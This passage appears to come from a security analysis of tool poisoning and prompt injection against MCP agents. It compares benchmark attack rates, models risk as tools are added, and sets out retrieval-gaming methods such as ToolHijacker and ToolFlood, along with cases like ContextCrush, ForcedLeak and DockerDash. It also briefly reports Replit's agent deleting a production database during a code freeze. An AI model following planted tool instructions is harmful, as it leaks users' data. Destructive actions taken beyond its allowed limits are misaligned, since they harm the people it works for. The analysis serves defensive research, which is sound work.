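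MCPTox's 72.8% is the result for the worst model, so the comparable figure from Shaikh and Montaruli is their own worst result, 49.7%, as they point out. Their 22.9% is an average over all models. Comparing a worst case with an average is reason enough not to conclude that the problem has shrunk by two thirds.

Even then, the two studies defined a successful attack differently. Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the model wrote the harmful call, and they didn't run the call. Shaikh and Montaruli required the agent to make the call or their web server to log a request. The studies also used different test cases and nearly all different models.

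The results for models that appear in more than one study give an idea of how much this matters:

| Model | Wang and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues, planted descriptions | Liu and colleagues | Shaikh and Montaruli |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 61.8% | 2.6% | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.7% | 52.5% | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | – | 66.9% | 89.7% | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70.9% | – | 90.0% | 3.6% |

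GPT-4o-mini looks either highly vulnerable or almost immune, depending on the test. The wording of the attacks is a likely reason. Zhang and colleagues' example of a planted instruction is a bare command to shut down a program, with no condition or excuse. Wang and colleagues supplied both, and their experiment with InjecAgent's instructions showed that doing so can make a large difference.

DeepSeek-R1's drop from 70.9% to 3.6% is harder to explain. Running the calls for real isn't a sufficient explanation, because Liu and colleagues also did that, confirmed each success from traces such as new files on the machine, and still got 90.0%. R1 may have hardly used tools in Shaikh and Montaruli's set-up. R1's rate was the same in all nine of the frameworks with similar overall results, which is what we would expect if it failed to act in any of them. Shaikh and Montaruli didn't measure whether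 the agents could complete their tasks without an attack, so their data can't show whether this happened. The same doubt applies to Gemma 3's 4.1%, but not to Claude Opus 4.8, whose hundreds of refusals show that it understood what it was reading.

Scoring can differ even between versions of the same benchmark. The version of *MCPTox* listed in Inspect Evals, a British government collection of AI tests, uses a language model to judge whether an attack succeeded.

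A success rate is therefore most useful for comparing models within one study. It doesn't estimate how often an ordinary user's agent will be hijacked, because that also depends on how many of the user's tools are malicious, and these tests always included at least one malicious tool.

### Are more capable models more vulnerable?

The best evidence for the claim in MCPTox is that turning on reasoning raised the attack success rate at all four sizes of Qwen3. The rate rose from 14.0% to 41.8% for the 8-billion-parameter version, for example, and from 23.7% to 58.5% for the 32-billion one. The evidence on size is weaker, because the rates with reasoning on did not rise steadily. From the smallest model to the largest, they were 41.8%, 27.1%, 58.5% and 50.6%. MCPTox illustrates the trend by comparing the 8-billion and 32-billion versions, the pair that fits it well.

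Part of the pattern arises because a model that can't make three correct tool calls can't carry out an attack that requires them. Liu and colleagues found that some attacks failed on Qwen3 32B because it couldn't follow the steps. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports something similar for the small model Gemma3-4B, which resisted attacks better than Qwen3-4B but was also worse at its normal tasks. Such a model isn't secure in any useful sense, and a more competent version could be more vulnerable.

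However, more capable models are not always more vulnerable. Anthropic's models were among the strongest of 2026, yet they did best in Shaikh and Montaruli's test. The rate fell from 14.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 1.9% for its successor, Sonnet 5. For Mistral, it rose from 21.6% for Mistral Large 2 to 43.7% for Mistral Large 3.

Shaikh and Montaruli infer that a developer's investment in alignment, meaning training a model to behave as intended, predicts the model's resistance better than its size or novelty does. This is plausible, but they had no data on what any developer invested. They also note that their scenarios build on published attacks, so a resistant model may instead have learned to recognise similar attacks during training. A low score would then overstate how well the model resists new attacks.

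*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also found no consistent link between a model's capability and its vulnerability. It tested 19 models against instructions hidden in files, terminal output and similar material, and compared attack success with scores on MMLU-Pro, an exam of general knowledge and reasoning. The correlation was −0.28, so the better models were, if anything, slightly less vulnerable. Among OpenAI's models, attacks succeeded 8.4% of the time against the small GPT-5-Nano, 26.3% against GPT-5 and 12.6% against the newer GPT-5.4. GPT-5 often treated an injected instruction as a legitimate step towards the user's goal, and it still finished the user's task in 94.3% of the attacked runs. These attacks didn't use tool descriptions, so they are only indirect evidence about tool poisoning.

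The claim from 2025 is therefore too strong. A model needs some capability to carry out an attack. Following instructions well makes it easier to misdirect, unless its developer also trains it to recognize whose instructions to follow. By July 2026, at least one developer had largely succeeded at this for known attacks.

### What fixed tests miss

All the benchmarks above use prewritten attacks, but a real attacker can keep trying. Only 635 of Shaikh and Montaruli's 9,720 outcomes changed between their two runs, so at least 1,478 of the 2,113 successful attacks had the same outcome both times. This stability means that an attacker who finds a text that works on a particular model and framework can expect it to keep working, at least until an update.

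Low rates also add up across many users. If 10,000 people using Claude Fable 5 installed a poisoned tool, and the test's 0.4% rate held in real use, the tool would misdirect about 40 of their agents.

Automated attacks can succeed more often than handwritten ones. Li and colleagues used a language model to refine implicit attacks from MCPTox and raised their success rate on DeepSeek-V3 from 44.8% to 78.4%. Their headline result is a rise from 48.2% to 84.2% on GPT-3.5-turbo, but the 48.2% baseline is doubtful because MCPTox itself reported at most 6.8% for handwritten attacks of this kind on that model. Dai and colleagues report that their optimised descriptions succeeded 95.32% of the time on cases from MCP Security Bench, even after screening by every filter they tested.

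Attacks tuned on weaker models don't necessarily work on stronger ones. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, one type of automated attack tuned on small open models succeeded less than 1% of the time on GPT-5. Attackers can avoid this problem if they can test directly on the target model, and anyone can buy access to most commercial models.

Benchmarks can also overstate the danger, because many of them test a single request or a short task. *SEAL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a task with 20 rounds of tool use. A poisoned description told them to call a malicious tool whenever a certain piece of corrupted text appeared, and the text appeared once, at a different point in each version of the task. Qwen2.5-72B sometimes called the tool when the text came early but almost never when it came later, and the smaller Qwen2.5-7B did not follow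 the instruction even at the start. Zhou and colleagues then designed a stronger attack that lasted longer, so a long task gives some protection against simple poisoning but not against a determined attacker.

The product around the model also affects whether an attack works. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 attacks that had worked in a bare-bones research agent and repeated them with the same models in the commercial coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI. Only 102 (22.4%) worked again. Some of the others would probably have failed on a rerun in the original agent too, since the team repeated only attacks that had already succeeded once.

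## What does each added tool do to an agent's attack surface?

Most attack tests give an agent one malicious tool and a few benign ones, but a working agent may have dozens of tools from many providers. Each new tool can add a provider who might be malicious, text that affects how the agent uses its other tools, a way for private data to leak, and more for the user to check. How much risk a tool adds depends mostly on who provides it and what it can do, so the number of tools alone is a poor measure of risk.

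### More suppliers

Suppose every MCP server has the same chance *p* of being malicious, independently of the others. The chance that an agent with *n* servers has at least one malicious server is:

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If *p* is 1%, the result is 9.6% for 10 servers and 39.5% for 50. But the 1% is only an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Chance that any one server is malicious | 1 server | 5 servers | 10 servers | 50 servers |
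|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 4.9% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.6% | 39.5% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 22.6% | 40.1% | 92.3% |

The formula counts servers, not tools, so a server with 300 tools adds no more to this figure than a server with one.

Real servers aren't independent. Ten servers from one company are probably all honest, or all at risk from the same break-in. If one malicious server always meant that all were malicious, the chance of having at least one would stay at 1% however many the user installed. Dependence can't raise that chance much above the formula's result, though, because the chance never exceeds *n* times *p*, which is 10% for 10 servers and 50% for 50.

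The chance also varies between users. Someone who installs tools only from a vendor's reviewed directory probably faces a lower risk than someone who follows a tutorial. *Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) surveyed 127 installation guides for MCP servers and found that 73% told readers to run code straight from a GitHub address without checking it for tampering.

There is little evidence on the value of *p*. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, collected 67,057 servers from six registries and scanned part of the collection. They found 18 servers with suspicious descriptions, which would be under 0.3% of those scanned even if the scan covered only a tenth of the collection. But a scan of descriptions misses malicious code and any change a provider makes later. They also found 833 servers with exploitable flaws in their code,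 so honest providers with exploitable servers may be a much more common problem than visibly hostile providers.

A server also remains a risk after installation because its provider can carry out a rug pull at any time. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* reports that a server set to use the latest version fetches new code whenever the agent loads it. Skills are somewhat protected because they are usually static files that users update by hand.

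Having a malicious server connected doesn't mean that it succeeds. If *a* is the chance that a malicious server's attack works, the chance of at least one successful attack is:

$$P_{\text{success}} = 1 - (1 - pa)^n$$

Shaikh and Montaruli's rates are 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 and 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro. If those rates held in real use, 1% of servers were malicious, and each malicious server made one attack, an agent with 50 servers would have a 0.2% chance of being misdirected with Fable 5 and a 22% chance with Nova Pro. A Nova Pro agent with a single server would have a 0.5% chance, more than the Fable 5 agent with 50. So the choice of model could matter more than the number of servers.

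### More interactions

The host puts all its tool descriptions into the same context, so any description can affect how the agent uses any other tool, as in tool shadowing. With *n* tools, there are *n*(*n* − 1) directed pairs in which the first tool's text could affect the use of the second, or 90 pairs for 10 tools and 2,450 for 50.

Users normally add whole servers, so the number of tool pairs rises in larger jumps. The median server in Afsar's sample offered 8 tools. If an agent has six servers of that size and the user adds a seventh, the 8 new tools form 768 pairs with the 48 tools from other providers.

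The count of 2,450 pairs can overstate the risk, because a pair is dangerous only if its first tool is malicious. One malicious tool among 50 has 49 possible targets, so the number of targets grows in proportion to the size of the tool set, not its square. An attacker would also gain little from many of those targets, such as a tool that looks up the weather. The full count matters mostly to a reviewer who doesn't know which tool is malicious, and even that reviewer can catch the obvious cases by checking the 50 descriptions for mentions of other tools.

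One server can also affect another through its tools' results, which enter the same context. In Maloyan and Namiot's tests, cross-server attacks succeeded 61.3% of the time when there was no barrier between servers. Blocking all data flow between servers cut that rate to 8.7%, but it also cut the share of tasks the agent completed from 94.2% to 61.8%. Many legitimate tasks need data to pass between servers, such as when an agent reads a setting from a file and then uses it to query a database.

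The study examined the late-2024 version of MCP, which also let servers send prompts to the model through the host, a feature called sampling. None of the three hosts examined showed users that these prompts came from a server. Attacks through sampling succeeded 58% to 72% of the time, depending on the model. An added server could therefore influence the agent without offering any useful tool.

A tool may still affect an agent after it is removed. Li and Gao found that a model could request a tool that no longer existed but still appeared in the conversation, and the host would go ahead with the call. They call this a context-dangling tool. The host could have checked the request against its current tool list.

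### More routes for private data

To steal data through an agent, an attacker usually needs a way to get instructions in, a tool that reads something private, and a way to send it out. Consider an agent with these nine tools:

| Role | Tools | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Takes in text that outsiders can write | Web page reader, email inbox, bug tracker | 3 |
| Reads private data | Files, calendar, customer database, chat history | 4 |
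| Sends data out | Email sender, web requests | 2 |

An attacker can combine any one tool from each row, so there are 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 routes. For example, instructions on a web page could lead the agent to look up a customer and email the record to a stranger. Adding a third tool that sends data out would raise the number of routes to 36. Removing the original two instead would leave no routes, and the agent would still have seven of its nine tools.

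The number of routes can grow faster than the number of pairs. An agent with three tools in each role has 27 routes, and one with ten in each role has 1,000. But the number of routes doesn't measure the probability of theft, because the routes share the same tools and an attacker needs only one route that works. The largest change comes when an agent gets a tool in the one role it was missing, because it had no routes before, while a fifth tool for reading private files adds much less.

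A tool that looks harmless can still add attack routes. Invariant Labs' poisoned calculator both supplied the malicious instructions and carried the data away. Judging tools by their stated purpose therefore underestimates the number of routes when the provider is untrusted. A calculator from a trusted provider that accepts only numbers would add almost no attack surface.

The security company Noma analyzed such combinations and named five harmful patterns, Help Net Security reports. The first is the three-part route above, illustrated by a case called ContextCrush. A developer asks a coding agent for help, and the agent fetches documentation from a poisoned library on Context7. Hidden instructions in the documentation tell the agent to read local files and post their contents in a GitHub issue that the attacker controls, while the developer sees only ordinary coding help.

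In another case, ForcedLeak, the attacker submitted text through a website's sales enquiry form, and it became a record in the company's customer database. An employee later asked Salesforce's agent to process the enquiry. The agent treated the record as trustworthy, looked up private data and sent it out in the address of an image. Roles are therefore harder to assign than my nine-tool example suggests, because a company's own database can also be a source of untrusted text if outsiders can add records to it.

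Some harm requires no outward channel. In the DockerDash case, instructions in a software package's metadata led an assistant to run the attacker's commands on a developer's machine, so untrusted text and the ability to run code were enough. An agent can also do damage with no attacker involved, as when Replit's coding agent deleted a production database with more than 1,200 executive records during a code freeze.

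Noma also found that half of the MCP servers that can communicate externally both take in untrusted input and have access to sensitive data. Installing one such server can therefore give an attacker a complete route for stealing data.

Security Boulevard's *The Half of Agent Security You’re Not Governing* (2026) also reports Noma's findings that 76% of the servers in organisations had high-risk capabilities, 60% could change data or the state of a system, and one in four popular servers allowed arbitrary code execution. Noma, which sells protection against these risks, got the percentages by sorting hundreds of popular servers and skills into eight categories of risky capability. The percentages show what the tools could do if misused, but many tools, such as file editors, need those abilities to be useful.

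### More for users and models to keep track of

The user is supposed to catch what the model misses, but a longer list of tools makes this harder. If 50 tools follow Anthropic's advice of at least three sentences per description, the user has at least 150 sentences to read before getting to the parameters. Li and Gao compared Cursor, Windsurf, Claude Desktop and Cline, and found that some of these hosts show only the servers' names and connection status unless the user looks further.

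By default, these hosts ask the user to confirm every tool call. They also offer an auto-run mode, and its broadest setting lets every tool on every connected server run without confirmation. A user who chose that setting when the agent had two trusted servers has also approved the tools on any server added later. A narrower setting limits automatic calls to tools the user has picked.

Approval fatigue is the tendency to accept requests without reading them after seeing too many. It could make each added tool more dangerous, but only indirectly, because the number of requests depends on how many calls the agent makes rather than how many tools are installed. Fifty rarely used tools may produce fewer requests than one frequently used file editor. Li and Gao tested the software, not how people use it, so their work shows how users can stop checking requests but not how often they do. Users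 plausibly pay steadily less attention as they add tools, but this is still a conjecture.

A larger tool set is more likely to contain several tools that do the same job, and models often choose between near-identical tools by their position in the list. Each added tool also gives the model more to read, but it's less clear that the extra text makes a model easier to mislead. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* compared a short poisoned description with a 1,203-word version, which was padded with material about compliance standards and had the planted instruction near the start.

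| Model | Short description | Long description |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62% | 72% |

The padding made the attack less successful on two models and slightly more successful on the third. Claude ignored the malicious tool in all 40 runs, perhaps because so much irrelevant text looked suspicious. The test used one long description rather than many ordinary ones, so it gives only indirect evidence about large tool sets.

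### Tools that websites add during browsing

Even a user who checks every installed tool may not know all the tools an agent has, because the set can change while the agent is working. WebMCP, a new protocol, lets a website offer tools to a visiting agent, so the agent can call a checkout function, for example, instead of finding and clicking the right buttons.

Websites often load scripts from other companies, such as advertising networks. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* simulates an attacker who controls one of these scripts and uses it to add or replace tools. The researchers gave three models four tasks, ranging from searching a knowledge base to updating a graphics driver. An attack succeeded if the agent called the malicious tool and task data reached the attacker. These are the study's averages for the three models:

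| What the script did | Attack success | Original task completed |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced an honest tool during the session | 94% | 18% |
| Claimed the honest tool's name before the site could | 100% | 17% |
| Described a malicious tool as a required step | 59% | 81% |
| Combined a misleading description with an inserted or replaced tool | 61% | 85% |

Replacing a tool nearly always worked because the model could no longer choose the legitimate version. But it usually broke the task, so the user might notice. The misleading description worked less often but left most tasks intact. An attacker could probably avoid this trade-off by writing a replacement that also did what the legitimate tool did.

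The misleading description also worked more often when the tool appeared earlier. It succeeded 82% of the time when the tool appeared before the agent had handled anything sensitive, and 28% of the time when the tool appeared just before the final action, when fewer decisions were left to influence.

A hostile script can already read and change the page it runs on, so an agent's tools give the script something extra only if the agent brings information from elsewhere, such as the user's files or email. An agent with many other tools is likely to do this. Browsing also adds providers. Suppose a user has installed five servers and the agent visits 20 sites that offer tools. If each provider has a 1% chance of being malicious, the chance of meeting at least one malicious provider rises from 4.9% with the five servers to 22.2% with all 25 providers. These figures exclude the companies whose scripts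 the sites load.

### Do attacks work better among more tools?

More tools give an agent more chances to encounter an attacker, but they don't necessarily make a given attack more likely to work. Experiments have had mixed results, partly because they add different kinds of tools.

The clearest increase comes from Maloyan and Namiot, who connected agents to between one and five servers, with one server always under the attacker's control:

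| Servers | Attack success | Attacks that spread to other servers' operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.8% | – |
| 2 | 58.4% | 34.2% |
| 3 | 67.1% | 51.8% |
| 5 | 78.3% | 72.4% |

Each extra honest server cut the attack's failure rate by about a fifth, as if it gave the attack one more chance of about 20% to succeed. We would expect this pattern if every server added something new to misuse, as the honest servers in the study did by giving access to files, code repositories, databases and Slack messages. The experiment didn't separate the effect of the number of servers from the effect of what they could do, so adding servers with little to misuse, such as calculators, might not have had the same effect.

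There are other reasons not to extend the pattern to 50 servers. The three models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, all date from 2024. The one-server result is identical to the paper's rate for instructions hidden in data, a kind of attack that needs no second server, so the rows may compare different attacks as well as different numbers of servers.

Zhou and colleagues found that a larger set can defeat an attack designed for a smaller one. Their SEAL attack relies on a short string, which a computer search tunes until the model mentions a supposed error or contradiction in its reasoning and calls the malicious tool to fix it. They tuned one string for an agent with three tools and then gave the agent more. They also tuned a separate string for each larger set. The test used one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on a research task with Wikipedia, and the condition for the attack arose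 at six different points:

| Tools available | Successes when tuned for 3 tools | Successes when tuned for this number |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| 5 | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| 8 | 2 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| 20 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

With 20 tools, the original attack failed completely, but tuning it for the larger set brought its success rate back up to 66.67%. That is only four of six attempts, too few to tell whether a large set still gives some protection against a well-prepared attacker. But the result does show that an agent can look safer than it is when its defence is tested against an attack built for a different set of tools.

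An attacker wouldn't need to see the user's exact set-up. Zhou and colleagues argue that many agents for the same kind of work use the same public servers, so an attacker can install copies and tune the attack offline. In their main experiments, which used two or three tools, tuning took about two to five hours on one graphics processor. An unusual mix of tools might force an attacker to guess more, but those experiments didn't test this.

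Extra honest tools can also compete with the malicious one. Zhang and colleagues conclude from MCP Security Bench that attacks remain effective when agents have honest tools available. But they compared different types of attack with and without such tools, and didn't vary the number of honest tools. A closer comparison is between two versions of the attack in which a tool asks for an input it doesn't need. Only one version gave the agent an honest alternative to the malicious tool, but in that version the malicious tool also claimed to be the best in the world.

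| Model | No honest alternative | Honest alternative, malicious tool boasts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0% | 5.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.8% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 92.5% | 55.0% |
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 86.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 82.5% | 86.3% |
| Average of ten models | 76.5% | 42.5% |

On average, the attack worked much less often when the agent could choose an honest tool instead, despite the boast. But the honest tool gave GPT-5 and Qwen3 8B little or no protection, probably because the boast still led them to choose the attacker's tool. So an added tool can make an attack less likely to succeed if it offers a good alternative, such as a second weather service, or more likely to succeed if it offers something new to misuse, such as email.

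### Where the alarming percentages come from

According to widely repeated figures, risk rises steeply with each added server. Pynt (2025), which sells API security, announced that one MCP server carries a 9% "exploitation risk", two carry 36%, three more than 50%, and five or more over 70%. In *Quantifying Risk Exposure Across 281 MCPs*, Yosef puts the risk at 92% for ten servers.

Pynt's researchers got these numbers by examining 281 popular set-ups for two properties, not by attacking agents. They found that 72% had a sensitive capability, 13% accepted input from untrusted sources, and 9% had both properties, which Pynt classed as high risk. Yosef's summary likewise labels the figures "high-risk", but VentureBeat's headline, *MCP stacks have a 92% exploit probability*, presents them as the chance of an actual exploit.

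The growth doesn't follow from Pynt's own percentages either. From those shares, 28% of servers have no sensitive capability, 87% accept no untrusted input, and 24% have neither property. If a user picks *n* servers at random, the chance that the set contains both properties is:

$$P_{\text{both}} = 1 - 0.28^n - 0.87^n + 0.24^n$$

| Servers | Pynt's figure | Servers picked at random |
|---|---|---|
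| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 36% | 22% |
| 3 | 52% | 33% |
| 5 | over 70% | 50% |
| 10 | 92% | 75% |

Pynt must have combined the servers in some other way, perhaps by using sets that people are likely to install together. Real sets could well be riskier than random ones, since people choose tools that complement each other. But readers can't check the figures for combined servers without knowing how Pynt combined them, and none of those figures is the probability that an attack will succeed.

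Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, credits the 78.3% figure for five servers to Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, and calls it a measurement "at realistic scale". Maloyan and Namiot report the same rate for the same number of servers, so they are probably the real source. If so, the figure comes from a test in which one server was always hostile and the models were from 2024. It doesn't mean that an ordinary agent with five servers has a 78.3% chance of being attacked successfully.

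The main claims about growth therefore rest on very different kinds of support:

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| With 50 servers, the chance of at least one malicious server is 39.5% | Arithmetic, from an assumed 1% per server |
| Pairs of tools grow with the square of their number | Arithmetic, but most pairs are harmless |
| One new tool can open many routes for stealing data | Arithmetic, once somebody has correctly labelled what each tool can do |
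| Attacks succeed more often as servers with new powers are added | Measured with up to five servers, on 2024 models |
| A larger tool set can defeat an attack tuned for a smaller one | Measured on one small model and one task |
| Ten servers carry a 92% risk | A vendor's labels, combined by an unexplained rule |
| Users check less carefully as they add tools | Conjecture |

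## What changes when agents search a catalogue for tools?

Tool retrieval, the search that picks a few tools for each request, keeps most descriptions out of the model's context, including most poisoned ones. But it also gives providers a reason to game the search ranking, because an agent can't choose a tool that doesn't appear in the results.

### Why agents need a search

Tool definitions take up a lot of context, which developers measure in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, from November 2025, gives approximate figures for an agent with five servers:

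| Server | Tools | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 35 | 26,000 |
| Slack | 11 | 21,000 |
| Sentry | 5 | 3,000 |
| Grafana | 5 | 3,000 |
| Splunk | 2 | 2,000 |
| Total | 58 | 55,000 |

The model reads all of this before it reaches the user's request. At the same average of about 950 tokens per tool, a catalogue of 10,000 tools would need about 9.5 million. The developer pays for these tokens, and they leave less room for the files and messages the task needs.

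Long lists of tools also lead to mistakes. According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Tool search tool*, Claude gets worse at picking the right tool once it has more than 30 to 50 of them.

### How tool retrieval works

Many systems compare texts by meaning. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, which is a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The software does this once for each tool's metadata and again for each new request. It then scores every tool by cosine similarity:

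$$\text{score}(q,t) = \frac{q \cdot t}{\|q\|\,\|t\|}$$

Here *q* is the request's vector and *t* is the tool's. A score of 1 means they point in the same direction, and 0 means they are perpendicular. The software passes the *k* tools with the highest scores to the model, which chooses among them as usual.

Real vectors have hundreds of numbers or more, and no single number has a simple meaning. But suppose a vector had only three numbers, for weather, places and messages, and that "Will it rain in Lyon tomorrow?" had the vector (3, 2, 0).

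| Tool | Vector | Score |
|---|---|---|
| `get_forecast` | (4, 2, 0) | 0.99 |
| `weather_history` | (4, 1, 0) | 0.94 |
| `storm_alerts` | (3, 1, 3) | 0.70 |
| `find_restaurants` | (0, 3, 1) | 0.53 |
| `send_email` | (0, 0, 4) | 0.00 |

If *k* is 3, the model gets the first three tools and has to work out that past weather won't answer the question. Suppose a provider writes a description made up of typical questions about rain, and its vector is (3, 2, 0). That tool scores 1.00 and ranks first, which pushes `storm_alerts` off the list. Three such tools would push out all the others. The score depends only on the text, so it would be the same if the tool didn't work.

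Other systems match keywords. A common formula, BM25, scores a tool by the words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight. Some systems also use a second model, called a reranker, to reorder the best candidates.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI do it

Anthropic's built-in search uses keywords, not embeddings. Claude starts with the search tool and any tools the developer always loads. When it needs another tool, it writes a query in ordinary words for BM25 or as a text pattern. The search covers the names, descriptions and parameters of up to 10,000 tools and returns up to five by default, though Claude can ask for more. Developers can also supply their own search, including one based on embeddings.

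Anthropic says searching for tools typically cuts the tokens spent on tool definitions by over 85%. In its 2025 example, an agent with more than 50 tools used about 8,700 tokens before starting work, compared with 77,000 without the search. Accuracy on Anthropic's internal tests rose from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Opus 4.5. Anthropic has since replaced both models, and its current documentation gives no newer accuracy figures. The better model gained less, so current models may gain less still.

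OpenAI's *Tool search* describes a different design, for GPT-5.4 and later models. The model sees the name and description of each MCP server from the start, and loads the definitions of the server's tools when it needs them. The model also sees the name and description of any function that isn't in a server or other group, so for these functions the search mainly saves the space taken by their parameters. OpenAI publishes no figures for savings or accuracy.

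These designs expose the model to different text. Anthropic's search keeps a poisoned description out of the context until a query matches it. In OpenAI's design, the model always sees the server's own description, so an attacker could plant an instruction there. OpenAI says the model relies on such descriptions to decide what to load, which makes them an obvious place for promotional wording too.

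Both companies' tools search only what the developer has supplied, so an attacker still has to get a tool connected. *MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) lists this as the first condition for a successful attack. An agent that searches a public registry and installs what it finds removes that obstacle, because it can use a skill that its user has never seen.

Anthropic advises developers to use keywords that match how users describe their tasks, but a provider can also use such keywords to get calls for tasks its tool does badly.

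### Winning the search and then the choice

A provider now has to succeed twice:

$$P(\text{called}) = P(\text{retrieved}) \times P(\text{chosen} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

A tool that the model chooses 90% of the time when it sees it, but that appears in only 10% of searches, gets 9% of the calls. Persuasive wording can greatly increase how often the model chooses a tool it sees, but it may not make the tool appear in more searches.

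*Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) presents ToolHijacker, an attack that writes a malicious tool's description in two parts, one to get the tool retrieved and the other to get it selected. For the first part, a language model reads sample requests and describes a tool that could answer all of them. For the second, a language model proposes many versions, and the attacker keeps the one that gets the tool selected most often. The attacker does all this on a stand-in system, without access to the target's search, model or tools.

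The researchers added one malicious tool to a library of 199 tools and to another of 9,650. They chose seven tasks for each library and worded each task in 100 ways. The search returned five tools per request. The malicious tool was among them for every request in the small library and for 95.14% in the large one. GPT-4o chose it for 96.43% of requests in the small library and 85.14% in the large one.

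They also tested the two parts separately, on one task in the small library:

| Description used | Retrieved | Chosen by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Both parts | 100% | 99% |
| Retrieval part only | 100% | 5% |
| Selection part only | 65% | 63% |

When the search returned the tool, the selection part nearly always got the model to choose it, but the search missed the tool in about a third of cases. It would probably have missed it more often in a larger library, where more tools could have filled the five search results.

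*Spoofing the Toolbox* (Dai, Sun and Tao, 2026) points out that ToolHijacker's descriptions contain commands such as "always choose this tool", which detectors easily catch. The paper's own natural-sounding descriptions still got their tools chosen up to 92.13% of the time on GPT-5.

*From Allies to Adversaries* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, December 2024) describes an earlier attack, ToolCommander, and adds a third condition, that the tool's output must steer what the agent does next. The attack first plants tools that collect users' requests, then uses those requests to write descriptions that better match future requests. When the researchers couldn't see inside the search software, they joined the target requests together as the description. Any provider whose tool gets many calls could learn its users' wording in a similar way.

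The tests used a catalogue of over 16,000 functions, two research retrievers and three small models. The attack stole up to 91.67% of requests. It also reached a 100% success rate in some tests of disabling rival tools or forcing unnecessary calls, but those rates count only cases in which the agent had already called the malicious tool, so they exclude searches that failed to find it.

### Hiding the honest tools

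Under the ToolHijacker attack, the model can still choose a legitimate tool over the attacker's. *ToolFlood* (Jawad and Brunel, 2026) fills every place in the search results with fake tools, leaving the model no legitimate ones to choose from.

The attacker collects requests for a target task and has a language model write thousands of candidate tool descriptions, each suited to a batch of requests. A program then picks a small set that surrounds as many requests as possible. For a set *M* of at most *B* fake tools, it tries to maximise:

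$$\sum_{q \in Q} \min\{k,\; N(q)\}$$

Here *Q* is the set of requests, *k* is the number of results, and *N*(*q*) is the number of fake tools whose text is close to request *q*. If *k* is 5, a request with seven fake tools close to it counts no more than one with five, so the program uses its remaining fake tools for other requests.

Jawad and Brunel tested this attack on a catalogue of 11,759 tools, with ten target tasks. For each task, they built the attack from 100 requests and tested it on 50 others. The attack used 145 fake tools on average, or 1.2% of the catalogue. These filled all five places in the search results for 91% of the new requests, and agents called a fake tool 94.6% to 96.1% of the time, depending on the model. Adding 200 fake tools at random succeeded at most 1% of the time, so careful placement matters far more than the number of tools.

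The attack also worked with fewer fake tools. With 25, they filled the whole list for 81% of requests and received 93% of calls. With five, they filled it for 31% of requests and received 64% of calls.

Flooding depends much less on the model than ToolHijacker does, though it needs more tools. ToolHijacker gets most of the calls in a catalogue of similar size with just one. When flooding keeps legitimate tools out of the context, even a model that would have recognized the fakes can't pick a legitimate one. It can only refuse to use any tool or search again. At a fixed budget, flooding's success rates for GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini differed by no more than two percentage points.

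A longer list of results makes flooding harder. When the attacker prepared for five results and the system returned ten, the share of requests with no legitimate tool in the results fell from 82% to 52%. The agent still called a fake tool 80% of the time. Claude can ask for more than five results or try another query, but the experiment didn't test either option.

Jawad and Brunel also tried six defences against 100 fake tools. A filter for prompt injection had no effect, because the fake descriptions contained no instructions. Limiting each publisher to two places in the search results worked best, cutting the attack's success rate from 84.8% to 41.4%, but all the fake tools in that test came from one account, and an attacker could open several.

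### How much protection does search give?

*Surviving the Router* (Najjar, Scionis and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that search protects agents. Earlier tests of malicious skills usually gave the agent the skill directly. Najjar and colleagues made each malicious skill compete with 2,000 legitimate ones, and counted an attack as successful only if the malicious skill ranked first and the agent then ran its harmful script.

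Having agents search a catalogue for skills cut the success of existing attacks by 87% to 97%. The clean versions of the skills ranked first every time, but versions rewritten by an automated attack called SkillJect ranked first only about 11% of the time. Text that tells an agent to run a script has little to do with the user's request, so it probably weakens the skill's match with that request.

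Attackers can recover part of this loss. The researchers' own attack, CORSA, rewrites a skill first to rank well and then to get the agent to run its script. The rewritten skills ranked first for 32.3% of tasks, and the attack succeeded in 22.0% with GPT-5.4 as the agent's model. Success fell to 11.5% when the researchers reworded the tasks and to 5.4% on new tasks of the same kind. The last figure may be the most realistic, since real users would mostly bring new tasks.

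Wen, Deng and colleagues (2026) reported a much higher rate in *MetaCascade*. They copied skills, rewrote the metadata, and counted a success when the agent both retrieved the copy and chose it. This happened 74.24% of the time on average across two agents and four collections, one of which held 29,543 skills from ClawHub.

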